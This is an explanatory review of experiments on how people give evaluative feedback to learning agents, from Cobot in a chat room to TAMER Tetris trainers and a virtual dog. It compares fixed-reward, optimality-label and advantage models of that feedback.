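# Does Human Feedback Track an Agent's Current Behavior? The Experimental Evidence

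## What a trainer's praise or punishment might be measuring

Evaluative feedback is a positive, negative or zero score that a person gives to a learner's behavior. Parents give it when they hug a toddler who has just used the toilet, and dog owners give it with biscuits and scoldings. Since at least 2001, computer scientists have also had people train artificial agents this way. An agent is any program or robot that picks actions and adjusts its behavior according to what follows. In 2001, Charles Isbell and colleagues had a program learn from the feedback of users in an online chat room. The person who gives the scores is the trainer, and the behavior the trainer wants is the target policy. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that the method is attractive because someone who cannot perform a task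 can usually still tell a good attempt from a bad one.

The same praise can reflect different standards. Suppose a dog always runs to the house straight through the flowerbeds. One day it goes around them, by a needlessly long route, and the owner says "good dog". She may like that detour and always like it equally well, she may mistake it for the shortest route that avoids the flowerbeds, or she may praise it because it is better than what the dog did yesterday. These explanations can be told apart by her feedback only later, once the detour has become a habit, or once the dog has learned the short path and slips back to the long one.

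The owner's feedback is policy-independent if her score for the detour depends only on the detour and where the dog was standing, and policy-dependent if her score also depends on what the dog usually does.

### Policy, value and advantage

Researchers state the difference exactly using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward. A state, s, is the situation the agent is in, such as the dog's position in the yard. An action, a, is something the agent can do there, such as stepping left. A policy, π, is the agent's current way of choosing actions. π(s,a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the probabilities in each state add up to 1. A reward is a number the agent receives immediately after an action.

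Value is a forecast of reward. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, illustrate the difference with honey. Eating honey is rewarding in itself. Opening the jar is not, but it has value because honey follows. In symbols, V(s) is the total reward that an agent can expect from state s onward if it keeps to its current policy, with distant rewards usually counting for somewhat less than near ones. The action-value Q(s,a) is the same forecast on the supposition that the agent takes action a right now and only then goes back to its policy. V is therefore the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

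V(s) = Σ π(s,a) Q(s,a), summing over the actions a.

The advantage of an action is the gap between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

An action has a positive advantage if its expected return is higher than the agent's average in that state, and a negative advantage if it is lower. V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so the advantages in any state, weighted the same way, sum to zero.

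### Three models of feedback

Under the fixed-reward model, feedback is a numeric reward for an action in a situation. Better actions earn higher numbers, and the numbers do not change as the agent learns. TAMER, a training method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, builds on an assumption of this kind. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes TAMER as assuming that the trainer has an internal reward function that assigns −1, 0 or +1 to each action in each state. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues instead describe the score as the action's value under an ideal policy that the trainer has in mind. The two descriptions differ on whether the trainer considers an action's later consequences, but in both, the score does not depend on the agent's current behavior.

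Under the optimality-label model, feedback is a statement that an action is or is not the right one, and the statement may be mistaken. Shane Griffith and colleagues built this into an algorithm, Advise, in 2013. Their trainer gives the correct label with probability C, and the algorithm counts the "right" labels for an action minus the "wrong" ones, a difference Δ. The probability that the action is a good one is then

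C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If the trainer is correct 80 percent of the time, one "right" label gives a 0.8 probability that the action is right, and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 0.94. The labels don't show how good or bad an action is, so a near miss and a disaster are both labeled "wrong".

A trainer's feedback can be a reward for the learner to maximize or a signal about which actions are correct. The two can look identical when the trainer scores a single choice, but they can lead to different behavior over a sequence of choices. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog whose owner gives it a biscuit for each step along the path toward the house. A dog that takes each biscuit to mean "correct" walks home, but a dog that wants as many biscuits as possible does better by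 repeatedly stepping forward and back. Suppose the house is three steps away, each step toward it earns 1 point, a step back earns nothing, and each step of delay cuts a reward by a tenth. Walking straight home is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points, while pacing back and forth forever is worth about 5.26. Ho and colleagues reason that people who intend their feedback as a reward to maximize should avoid creating such loops, or remove them once the learner exploits them, while people who intend it as a signal have no reason to do so.

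Both models are policy-independent. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed a third, the advantage model, in which feedback is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that situation. They built a learning algorithm on it, COACH, in which the human score stands in for the advantage. The models make different predictions at three moments in training:

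| What the agent does | Fixed reward | Optimality label | Advantage over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor agent does something better, though still not the best | The action's usual score | "Wrong" | Praise |
| A good agent repeats a good action that is now routine | The same praise as the first time | "Right", as the first time | Praise that shrinks toward zero |
| A good agent slips back to a middling action | The same score as when the action was an improvement | "Wrong", no harsher than before | Punishment, larger the further the fall |

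### One situation, three actions

The example below illustrates the predictions by adding numbers to an argument that MacGlashan and colleagues made in an earlier version of their paper. In one situation, the agent can choose among three actions, worth 0, 6 and 10 to the trainer. Each action leads out of this situation, and the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else, so these values stay the same whatever it does here. The agent has a habit of almost always taking the same action in this situation. The advantage of each action depends on that habit as follows.

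| Action taken now | Agent habitually takes the worst action | Agent habitually takes the middle action | Agent habitually takes the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (worth 0) | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Middle (worth 6) | +6 | 0 | −4 |
| Best (worth 10) | +10 | +4 | 0 |

In the middle row, the same action in the same situation earns clear praise from a trainer used to the worst action, nothing from one used to the middle action, and a scolding from one used to the best. A fixed-reward trainer gives it the same score whatever the agent usually does. A trainer who labels actions right or wrong always calls it wrong, except by mistake, because a better action was available.

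The fixed-reward trainer's one score does not have to be +6. She can set her zero anywhere, and if she measures down from the best action, she will give −4 every time. So neither a single scolding for a middling action nor a single word of praise is evidence against a fixed reward. Under this model, though, the score cannot change when only the agent's habits have changed. To tell the models apart, an experiment has to hold the situation and the action constant and vary the agent's history.

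Habits change gradually in practice, and the advantage changes with them. If we leave out the middle action, an agent that takes the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise averages 10p, so the best action has an advantage of 10 − 10p. That is 9 when p is 0.1, 5 when p is 0.5, and 1 when p is 0.9. As the agent improves, praise for the same correct choice falls from 9 to 1, even though the trainer hasn't lost interest or changed her mind. The worst action has an advantage of −10p, so punishment for the same mistake grows from −1 to −9.

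With fixed rewards, the average score per action rises from 1 to 5 to 9 because the agent does the good thing more often, and a trainer who labels actions likewise says "right" more and more often. The advantage trainer's average is zero at every stage. The average size of her feedback, ignoring sign, rises from 1.8 to 5 and then falls back to 1.8. The advantage model therefore does not quite predict that the trainer will say steadily less from the first minute, at least for an agent that starts out nearly always wrong. The model's clear prediction is about praise per good action, so testing it requires records that separate good actions from bad ones.

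MacGlashan and colleagues also note that once the agent's policy is optimal, every advantage is zero or negative, because no action can improve on it. A trainer whose feedback exactly matched the advantage would therefore never praise a flawless agent. Few dog owners train this way, which is a reason to treat the advantage as a possible approximation to human feedback. It might correctly predict the direction in which feedback changes but misplace the zero point.

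### Better than what?

An action's advantage is measured relative to a policy, and the two natural choices are the best policy and the agent's current one. Relative to the best policy, the three actions score −10, −4 and 0 whatever the agent currently does. These are the scores a fixed-reward trainer would give if she set the best action at zero. The feedback depends on the agent's behavior only when advantage is measured relative to its current policy.

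Feedback can also be measured against expert performance. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) generates artificial evaluative feedback by rating a stretch of behavior on its "optimality gap", the amount by which it falls short of what an expert policy would achieve. If the expert is optimal and tasks have a fixed length, this gap equals the stretch's expected regret. The ratings tracked the environment's own reward roughly linearly, as one would hope from a fixed standard. No human gave these ratings, but they show that a score can coherently mean "how much worse than it could have been". A trainer who meant this would appear to give comparative feedback while ignoring the agent's progress.

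A human trainer also has no direct access to the agent's policy. To give feedback that equals the advantage, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it, she would have to "peer inside" the learner. In practice she estimates the policy by watching, so the baseline in any real experiment is what she believes the agent usually does. An agent that takes the best action half the time will take it three times in a row in one case out of eight, and a trainer who has seen only those three occasions may well think the agent has learned the action and stop praising it. Experimenters can change a trainer's baseline by showing her a few episodes or telling her how good the agent is. But her reliance on an estimate also makes it harder to check the size of her feedback against a computed advantage, which is based on the true policy.

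The three-action example kept Q constant by making the agent perfect everywhere else. In a longer task, Q also depends on the agent's later behavior. A step toward the house has little value if the dog then reliably wanders off into the garden, and it gains value once the dog has learned the rest of the path. An advantage trainer may therefore praise an early step more because the later steps have improved, while praising the later steps less.

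### Why the answer matters, and what professionals do

MacGlashan and colleagues showed in simulation that a learner that misreads the scores can fail badly. Their agent had to reach a goal on an 8-by-5 grid without crossing a row of forbidden cells. They generated three kinds of feedback that come close to the three models. "Task" feedback gave +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell and nothing otherwise. "Action" feedback added +1 whenever the agent's choice matched an optimal policy. "Improvement" feedback was the advantage over the agent's current policy. They ran each combination of feedback and learning algorithm 99 times. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes reward, did well on task feedback but poorly on action feedback, where it found loops like the one with the biscuits. TAMER did well on action feedback, but on improvement feedback 29 percent of its runs made no progress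 in 100 episodes. COACH handled both action and improvement feedback, but did poorly on task feedback until the experimenters changed a setting so that a score could affect earlier moves. The simulation shows that the kind of feedback matters, but because a program computed all the scores, it doesn't show which kind people give.

Behavior analysts study how consequences change behavior, and they train others in what kind of feedback to give. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, who cite Raymond Miltenberger's textbook *Behavior Modification* (2011), trainers in that field learn three strategies. With diminishing returns, praise for a good action shrinks as the learner adopts it. With differential feedback, the size and sign of the feedback depend on how much better or worse the behavior is than before. With policy shaping, which is unrelated to Griffith's work of the same name, the trainer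 praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishes it once it no longer is. The advantage reproduces all three patterns, as the middle row of the table and the fall from 9 to 1 show, and this is a large part of the case for it as a model. In the earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues describe the link to behavior analysis more cautiously, writing that the three strategies "can be viewed as operationalizations" of established reinforcement schedules, so the exact definitions are partly their own.

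The same version gives practical reasons for the techniques. Reducing praise over time saves the trainer effort and removes the need to announce that training is over. Varying the size of feedback shows the learner what is urgent. Praising partial improvements guides the learner long before it can manage the full behavior. These benefits are good reasons for professionals to learn the techniques, and may lead some amateurs to discover them too. But if trainers have to learn the techniques from a textbook, they may not come naturally, and professional advice is weak evidence of how people without training give feedback.

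In a 2017 experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues with untrained people, the same walk by a virtual dog drew praise after bad walks and scolding after middling or good ones. Recent writing often treats the question as settled. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that alter rewards during training, states that MacGlashan and colleagues showed human feedback to be policy-dependent, and that an advantage represents such feedback better than a reward does. These are separate claims, because feedback could shift with the agent's habits without being equal to the advantage, or even close to it. How well any of the three models fits what trainers record is a further question. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2019 that the nature of the feedback may vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions, in which case no single model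 will fit everyone.

It is an empirical question whether untrained people praise improvement, let their praise fade and punish regressions without being told to. In several earlier studies, researchers had noticed that trainers tend to give less feedback as a session goes on, and they first thought this simpler pattern hinted at an answer.

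## Trainers who give less feedback as training goes on

An early record of tapering, a fall in how often or how strongly a trainer gives feedback, comes from an online chat room. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that the researchers ran as a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual mansion where users type speech and gestures to one another. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. From September 1999 it answered questions and reported statistics on who talked to whom. In May 2000 the researchers also let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions, such as proposing politics as a topic, introducing two users to each other, commenting on the mood of the room, starting a "roll call" (a word game in which people sign up to a shared sentiment) or staying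 silent.

Any user could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command. The program also treated a hug as mild praise and a spank as mild punishment, since users already typed both to one another in play. It learned a separate policy for each user from that user's feedback alone, and combined the policies of the users in the room. Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions of this kind and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave 20 or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more, including one the researchers call User M, who gave 594. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports the same 3,171 events, so the two papers count as one observation.

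A reinforcement learner that is doing well normally collects more reward over time, but Cobot's average reward per action fell over the five months. The average absolute reward, which counts a punishment as much as a reward, fell too. Both averages fell for the community as a whole and for two of the most devoted trainers, User M and User S. So the users were giving Cobot less feedback of either kind, rather than simply turning against it.

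Isbell and colleagues offer two reasons why users gave Cobot less feedback over time. First, tastes change. People in LambdaMOO prize novelty, so a feature that excites them at first may irritate them later. Second, once Cobot seemed to behave as users wished, they no longer bothered to reward its correct actions or punish its occasional mistakes. The evidence for the second reason comes from two users, M and S. M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them with probability 0.99. S liked comments on the state of the room, and S's policy chose those with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice among the nine actions. Cobot's behavior shifted toward each user's tastes when that user was present, yet both gave less feedback as the months went by.

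M fits the satisfied-user explanation well. S fits it less well, because the learned policy still put 62 percent of its probability on other actions. S gave less feedback even though the policy still had much to improve, which looks at least as much like waning interest as satisfaction.

The story also only partly fits the advantage model. That model predicts harsher punishment for mistakes as the agent improves, but the satisfied users Isbell and colleagues describe leave mistakes unpunished. Their description is an impression, since the paper has no count of feedback per good action and per mistake. Because the chat-room study had no comparison group and users could leave at any time, it cannot rule out any explanation of the decline.

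### Reasons to go quiet

MacGlashan and colleagues list the chat-room study among the earlier signs that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but they also name trainer fatigue as a possible explanation. Isbell and colleagues give two others, boredom and contentment. All four explanations predict less praise for a well-trained agent, but they differ on what the trainer does if the agent then gets worse.

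| Why the trainer gives less feedback | Praise for a good action that is now routine | Feedback when the agent slips back into an old mistake |
|---|---|---|
| She compares each action with what the agent usually does | Shrinks | Punishment, harsher than early in training |
| She is tired | Shrinks, like all her feedback | Weak or missing |
| She is bored | Shrinks, like all her feedback | May revive, because something has changed |
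| She thinks the agent no longer needs help | Stops | Resumes at its old strength once she sees that the slip is lasting |

Because silence counts as a score of zero, a trainer who gives less feedback when she thinks her help is no longer needed is, strictly speaking, also giving feedback that depends on the agent's policy, even though her opinion of the action hasn't changed. If a dog now always walks around the flowerbeds, its owner may say nothing because she thinks this is as good as ever but sees no point in mentioning it, or because she no longer thinks it is anything special. We can't tell which from her silence.

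Most of the early studies measured how often people gave feedback but not how positive it was, and the two can change separately. Suppose two trainers each praise eight actions in ten at the start. Later, the first praises two in ten and punishes two, so her average score per action falls from 0.8 to zero. The second praises four in ten and punishes none, so all her feedback is still praise. Both now respond half as often, so a count of button presses can't distinguish them. Tiredness alone would produce the second trainer's pattern, while a trainer who compares the agent with its own recent behavior could well produce the first.

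*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, in its discussion of user fatigue, that people give less feedback over time and that their feedback becomes less positive. It treats the decline in positive feedback as a loss of quality. That follows only if trainers apply a fixed standard. If they instead judge each action against the agent's current behavior, giving less praise as the agent improves is accurate feedback. The survey then cites a finding that people give more positive feedback when they notice an agent improving, and concludes that feedback is policy-dependent, but it doesn't relate this finding to the decline in positive feedback.

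### Teaching a Tetris player, or only critiquing one

Two experiments from 2012 studied this question in the laboratory. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin train TAMER agents to play Tetris. Each action was the placement of one piece. While the agent placed the next piece, the trainer could score the previous placement by pressing one key for positive feedback or another for negative. Repeated presses strengthened the score, up to 4 in either direction. The researchers recorded how often trainers gave feedback in each block of 80 placements. To measure how well each person had taught the agent, they also froze a copy of it at the end of every block and had the copy play 20 games.

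Most of the team expected that people who knew they were teaching would cut their feedback sharply once the agent did reasonably well. If so, researchers might have to deceive trainers to get enough feedback. A contrary hunch was that people who believe they are teaching pay more attention and so give more feedback. To test this, the researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. The agents actually learned from both groups.

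Over 720 placements, the groups did not differ in how often they gave feedback (p > 0.60) or in how well their agents played (p > 0.33), and no difference emerged as training went on. Having too few people in a study can also produce this result, so Knox and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a standard spread of possible differences. The data favored no difference by 4.67 to 1 for feedback frequency and 4.28 to 1 for performance. By convention, a ratio above 3 counts as substantial evidence.

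If trainers gave less feedback mainly because they believed the agent no longer needed help, the critics should have kept giving feedback after the teachers stopped, since a recording never needs help. But the critics and teachers behaved alike, so that belief is probably not the main reason. The other three explanations remain possible, because someone watching a recording can still compare the agent with its earlier play and can get tired or bored.

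There may not have been much tapering to explain. Students were instructed to press a key if the agent had made a good or a bad move, and both groups pressed often. MacGlashan and colleagues cite the paper by Knox and colleagues as an observation of tapering, but its reported statistical tests compare the two groups and do not test whether feedback fell over time.

### When the agent plays worse on purpose

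In their second experiment, Knox and colleagues made the agent play worse when its trainer stopped giving feedback. They reasoned that if the trainer's attention drifted, she would come back when the agent started to blunder and give it more feedback to learn from. This is the closest the early work comes to testing how people respond when an agent's performance regresses.

They first changed the instructions, which now told students to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. The new wording seems to have mattered a good deal, because students with the ordinary agent gave feedback less often than the teachers in the first experiment, although the two groups were otherwise almost identical. How much feedback trainers give evidently depends partly on how the experimenter words the request, regardless of what the agent does.

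There were three groups of students. For 19 students, the agent always chose the placement it predicted would earn the highest score, which the researchers call greedy play. For another 30, the agent tracked how often the trainer had recently given feedback and chose worse placements when that rate dropped. The latest placement made up 80 percent of the rate, so if a trainer who had responded to everything let one placement pass, the rate fell from 1 to 0.2. The agent then chose at random among five options, ranging from the placement it thought best to the one it thought worst, and the poorer options were generally more likely when the rate was lower. The remaining 30 students were a control for the effect of bad play itself. Each trained an agent that played badly according to the feedback rate of someone in the second group, so its bad play followed a similar schedule but didn't respond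 to its own trainer.

Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The greedy agents learned to play better than the agents in the reactive group (p = 0.015) and the control group (p = 0.024).

Many agents never learned the game. Late in training, 23 of the 79 cleared at most one line per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. Deliberate mistakes are hard to notice in an agent that always plays badly, so the researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, and ignored the first two blocks. In this subset, the reactive group gave more feedback than the control and greedy groups, though the difference from the greedy group was only marginal (p < 0.1). The confidence intervals for the reactive and greedy groups just overlapped, with the greedy group's upper bound at 0.83 and the reactive group's lower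 bound at 0.82.

Knox and colleagues claim on this basis to have established the first causal connection between misbehavior and a teacher's attention. The evidence is too thin to establish that, though it justifies a larger experiment. The subset has only 36 people. It includes 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because the researchers dropped both members of a matched pair if either failed the test. Because the treatment itself affected how well the agents learned, selecting people by that measure also undoes the random assignment that made the comparison fair.

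If that larger experiment confirmed it, fatigue could not fully explain the decline in feedback, because trainers would have shown that they could still give more when the agent blundered. The result would still not show that people punish regression as the advantage model predicts. The paper does not report whether the extra feedback was punishment, or whether trainers used to good play scored a blunder more harshly. A trainer who applies a fixed standard and mostly responds to mistakes would also give more feedback when there are more mistakes. Tetris also makes it hard to hold the situation and the action constant while varying the agent's history, because the game has more than 2^200 possible states and a trainer will almost never see the same board twice.

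The only finding about the sign of feedback is that students in every group in both experiments gave more positive than negative feedback per placement, measured by the total strength of their scores (p < 0.025 in each case), as Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had observed in an earlier study. Because advantages average out to zero, the surplus of praise counts somewhat against the exact version of the model, but a trainer whose idea of the agent lags behind its progress would also keep praising it longer than the true advantage warrants.

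### Showing trainers a score

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues had volunteers train a Tetris agent in a web browser, as often as they wished over seven days. Unlike trainers in a laboratory, who stay for the session, these volunteers could stop whenever they liked. The researchers recruited 70 people from more than ten countries and analyzed 51, leaving out those who never started or who came back under the wrong ID.

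Sixteen people used the ordinary interface. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines their agent had cleared in each game. The remaining 19 saw a chart of the agent's "uncertainty", which measured how far the current board was from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. Praise or punishment on an unfamiliar board lowered the bar, whether or not it was deserved.

| | Ordinary interface | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
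|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Placements watched, relative to ordinary | 1 | 6.65 | 3.74 |
| Key presses, relative to ordinary | 1 | 2.65 | 4.90 |
| Key presses per placement, relative to ordinary | 1 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts led people to train longer and press more keys. The increase in placements with the uncertainty chart was not significant (p = 0.076, one-tailed), and neither were the differences in the agents' final performance (p ≥ 0.24).

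The fourth row divides presses by placements. Trainers in the performance-chart group gave far more feedback in total but only about 40 percent as much per placement. People who train longer spend more of their time with a competent agent, so the lower rate would be expected if they say little about its routine good moves. It would also be expected if they were only half watching a game that runs on by itself. The figure is also a ratio of group averages, which a few people who train for a very long time can dominate, and the longest training ran to about 20,000 placements.

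In the later journal version of the study, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), nearly all the improvement in the agents' play came in the first 600 placements. Trainers with the ordinary interface had all stopped by placement 2,800, well after their agents had leveled off. An agent that has stopped improving has a roughly constant policy, so the advantage of each action is roughly constant too. The advantage model therefore explains why feedback might fall during the first 600 placements, but any further fall needs another cause. Trainers may have become bored, or been slow to notice that the agent had reached its limit. Some of the later decline in total feedback must also come from trainers who quit, and that part is little evidence of how the remaining trainers judged each move.

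Because Li and colleagues assigned the interfaces at random, they can rule out the simple explanation that trainers stop when they are too exhausted to continue. People with the ordinary interface stopped early, while similar people with a chart continued for thousands more placements. Boredom remains a good explanation, since a chart makes a dull job somewhat like a game. Another is that trainers believed the agent needed no more help, which a bar marked "high" uncertainty would tend to correct. The study provides no evidence about policy-dependent judgment, because it counted key presses and did not compare scores for the same move at different stages of training.

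Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback, but their agents had the lowest average final performance. To investigate why, Li and colleagues altered the records of trainers who had used the ordinary interface. Wherever a trainer had given no feedback, they inserted random praise or punishment with a fixed probability, as if the trainer were pressing keys just to lower a bar on the chart. They then trained new agents on the altered records. With a probability of 25 percent, the new agents came close to the uncertainty group in both final performance and average uncertainty, though after the first 400 placements a probability of 50 percent matched the uncertainty better. The simulation doesn't prove that people pressed keys at random, but it shows how feedback could increase without reflecting any judgment of the agent.

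*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later TAMER experiment, found that the number of steps on which trainers gave feedback rose early in training and then fell sharply, rather than declining steadily. This happened in all four conditions, which varied whether the setting was competitive and whether the researchers asked trainers to use facial expressions as well as keys. The advantage model predicts this pattern for an agent that is nearly always wrong at first. But the same pattern would appear if trainers needed time to get used to the task and later tired of it.

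None of these studies reports how tired its trainers were. Researchers can measure effort directly, as cognitive load. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out to compare feedback that a robot requests with feedback that people volunteer, and it treats human effort separately from the information in the feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues dealt with fatigue by giving every trainer three episodes, so trainers who had seen bad behavior and trainers who had seen good behavior had worked equally long when they scored the walk used for the comparison.

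## Praise for a virtual dog that improves day by day

Ho and colleagues had people train a virtual dog in their 2019 experiments. In the experiments with a single dog, every trainer watched it take the same steps and had to score each one, so we can follow the praise for a correct step from early training until well after the dog has stopped making mistakes. We can't do this with the chat-room and Tetris studies, which mostly counted how often trainers responded.

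Ho and colleagues mainly asked whether people mean their feedback as a reward to maximize or as a signal about which actions are correct. They measured fading praise only because it bears on that question, and their design lacks some comparisons that would help here. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had already reported two of the experiments, and Ho's master's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, gives results for individual trainers that the 2019 article leaves out. Experiments like these are rare, and *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) still describes research on how teachers use praise and criticism as limited.

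### The path and the slider

The dog's yard has nine tiles:

| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Path (start) | Garden | Garden |

The trainer has to teach the dog to reach the house without entering the garden, which takes four steps: up, up, right, right. Ho and colleagues call the first three "intermediate" steps because only the fourth ends the walk.

After each step, the trainer sets a slider with five marks: a mild but uncomfortable shock (−1), "Bad dog" (−0.5), doing nothing (0), "Good dog!" (0.5) and a few treats (1). The slider starts at "doing nothing", and trainers can stop it anywhere. In the first experiment, 79 percent of the scores were within 0.05 of a mark, so people were mostly using a five-point scale. An average of 0.43 therefore combines scores from people who praised, gave treats or did nothing, and doesn't mean that the typical trainer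 chose a score just below "Good dog!".

Adding up scores from such a scale makes sense only if a shock and a biscuit roughly cancel out. The instructions told trainers to treat the two halves of the scale as balanced, and Ho and colleagues checked whether they did by asking if the dog would prefer a shock followed by a biscuit, or nothing. Sixteen of 39 trainers chose the shock and biscuit, 16 chose nothing and 7 thought the dog wouldn't care. When the choice was between two scoldings followed by two rounds of praise and nothing, 25 thought the dog would prefer the feedback, so trainers counted mild praise as somewhat stronger than mild scolding.

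Another worry is that physical and verbal feedback are different kinds of thing. In Experiment 1b, 40 people used a slider with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used one with only verbal feedback, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.32).

### Twenty-four dogs with no past

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online scored 24 single steps, one for every possible move in the yard. A different dog took each step, and the researchers colored the dogs differently to make this obvious. No step began where the previous one had ended. The scores therefore show how people judge a step when they know nothing about the dog's habits.

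Ho and colleagues grouped the trainers by how similar their scores were and found two large groups. The 15 people in one group praised the steps that were correct for reaching the house and punished the others. The 16 in the other praised any step onto a permitted tile, even when the dog was walking back toward the start. The remaining 8 fell into several smaller groups. The group sizes depend on the method. In 2015, Ho and colleagues had used a different measure of similarity on the same data and found groups of 17, 17 and 5. In both analyses, a little under half of the trainers scored the tile the dog stepped onto and paid little attention to its direction.

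Most of these trainers had understood the task. Before starting, everyone wrote down what the dog was supposed to learn, and 11 of the 16 mentioned the house. In Experiment 1b, most people (55 of 80) praised both a step along the path and the step that undid it. A trainer who labels actions right or wrong should do this only by mistake, since walking away from the house is never the right action.

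Ho and colleagues suggest that the people who scored tiles may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and the rest later. That strategy would resemble the policy shaping that behavior analysts teach, but it can't explain all of the praise. In the top left corner the dog can only move right toward the house or back down, and both moves lead to path tiles. The advantages in any situation average out to zero, so these two moves can't both be better than what the dog usually does there. A trainer who praises both is judging the tile by a standard that doesn't depend on the dog's habits, as in the fixed-reward model.

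The scores from the group that marked correct actions are harder to interpret. People could have given these scores by labeling actions as right or wrong, or by comparing each step with what an untrained dog would probably do. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a dog whose behavior changes over time.

### Eight days and thirteen days with one dog

In Experiment 2a, 37 people each trained one dog for eight game days. A day ended when the dog entered the house or had taken six steps. Unknown to the trainers, the researchers had scripted every step in advance. They generated the steps at random, with a set probability of a correct step that rose over the days. Every trainer saw the same steps, so differences between trainers could not come from differences in the dogs' behavior. Experiment 2b used the same design with 41 new people and a longer run of perfect days.

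| | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right step, days 1–2 | 0% | 0% |
| Day 3 | 55% | 45% |
| Day 4 | 90% | 90% |
| Day 5 | 90% | 100% |
| Further perfect days | 6 and 7 | 6 to 11 |
| Dog walks a loop through the garden | Day 8 | Day 12 |
| Relapse to a 45% chance | None | Day 13 |

(Ho and colleagues analyze praise for right steps from day 2 of the longer experiment, when by their stated rule the dog should have taken none, so the rule they actually ran may have differed slightly.)

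The trainers in Experiment 2a seem to have believed that the dog was responding to their feedback. They all rated it as at least somewhat responsive, and they rated their own skill as trainers at 5.48 out of 7 on average.

Praise for the three intermediate steps declined slowly in both experiments. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores, with a separate starting level and rate of change for each trainer. The average score fell by about 0.034 a day from day 3 to day 8 in Experiment 2a, and by about 0.047 a day from day 2 to day 12 in Experiment 2b. Both declines are statistically significant (p < 0.001). If trainers kept to the marks on the slider, about one trainer in fifteen moved down by one mark each day in Experiment 2a, for instance from treats to "Good dog!", and about one in eleven did in Experiment 2b.

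The praise also stayed well above zero. On day 8 of Experiment 2a, it was about 0.65, above the "Good dog!" mark. On day 12 of Experiment 2b, after seven perfect days, it was about 0.43. The dog left the path on day 12, but only after the three intermediate steps, so trainers scored those steps before they saw it leave.

The advantage model instead predicts that praise for a right step will shrink in proportion to the dog's chance of a mistake, as in the three-action example, provided that the gap in worth between a right step and a wrong one stays the same. In Experiment 2a, the chance of a mistake was 0.45 on day 3, 0.10 on days 4 and 5, and zero on days 6 and 7, so praise should fall by more than three quarters between days 3 and 4 and vanish by day 6. The fitted line falls by 0.034 a day, so working back from the day 8 score puts praise on day 3 at about 0.82. The model would then put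 praise on day 4 near 0.18, while the fitted line gives 0.79. A straight line can't show a sudden drop, but the day 8 score is a separate estimate and is far above zero.

The exact versions of the other two models also fail, though less badly. Both predict constant praise for a correct step, because a fixed reward doesn't shrink and a step labeled "right" on day 2 is still right on day 12. The label model at least gets the sign right, since the average score for a correct step was still positive after a week of flawless behavior. Roughly half of the early praise remained in Experiment 2b, so a fixed standard plus some kind of fading describes the scores better than any of the three models alone.

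Trainers in Experiment 2a also gave more praise for intermediate steps closer to the house, as they might if they valued a step by how soon it leads to the goal. This fits a fixed reward based on an action's value, but not a label that only marks the action right or wrong. The evidence is weak, because the same tendency was smaller and not significant in Experiment 2b (p = 0.13).

### Who let their praise fade

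Trainers varied widely around these averages. In the thesis, Ho correlated each trainer's total daily score with the day number over the perfect days of Experiment 2b. The average correlation was −0.44, but only 17 of the 41 trainers had a significantly negative correlation, and only 3 of those 17 stopped rewarding the dog altogether. With so few days per person, a real but modest decline could easily fail to reach significance, so some of the other 24 were probably gradually reducing their praise too.

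The 16 people who said they had at least some experience training dogs had an average correlation of −0.74, compared with −0.25 for the 25 who had none (p < 0.001). Diminishing returns may therefore be partly a learned technique. However, the people with no experience also reduced their praise a little, and their average correlation is about two standard errors below zero.

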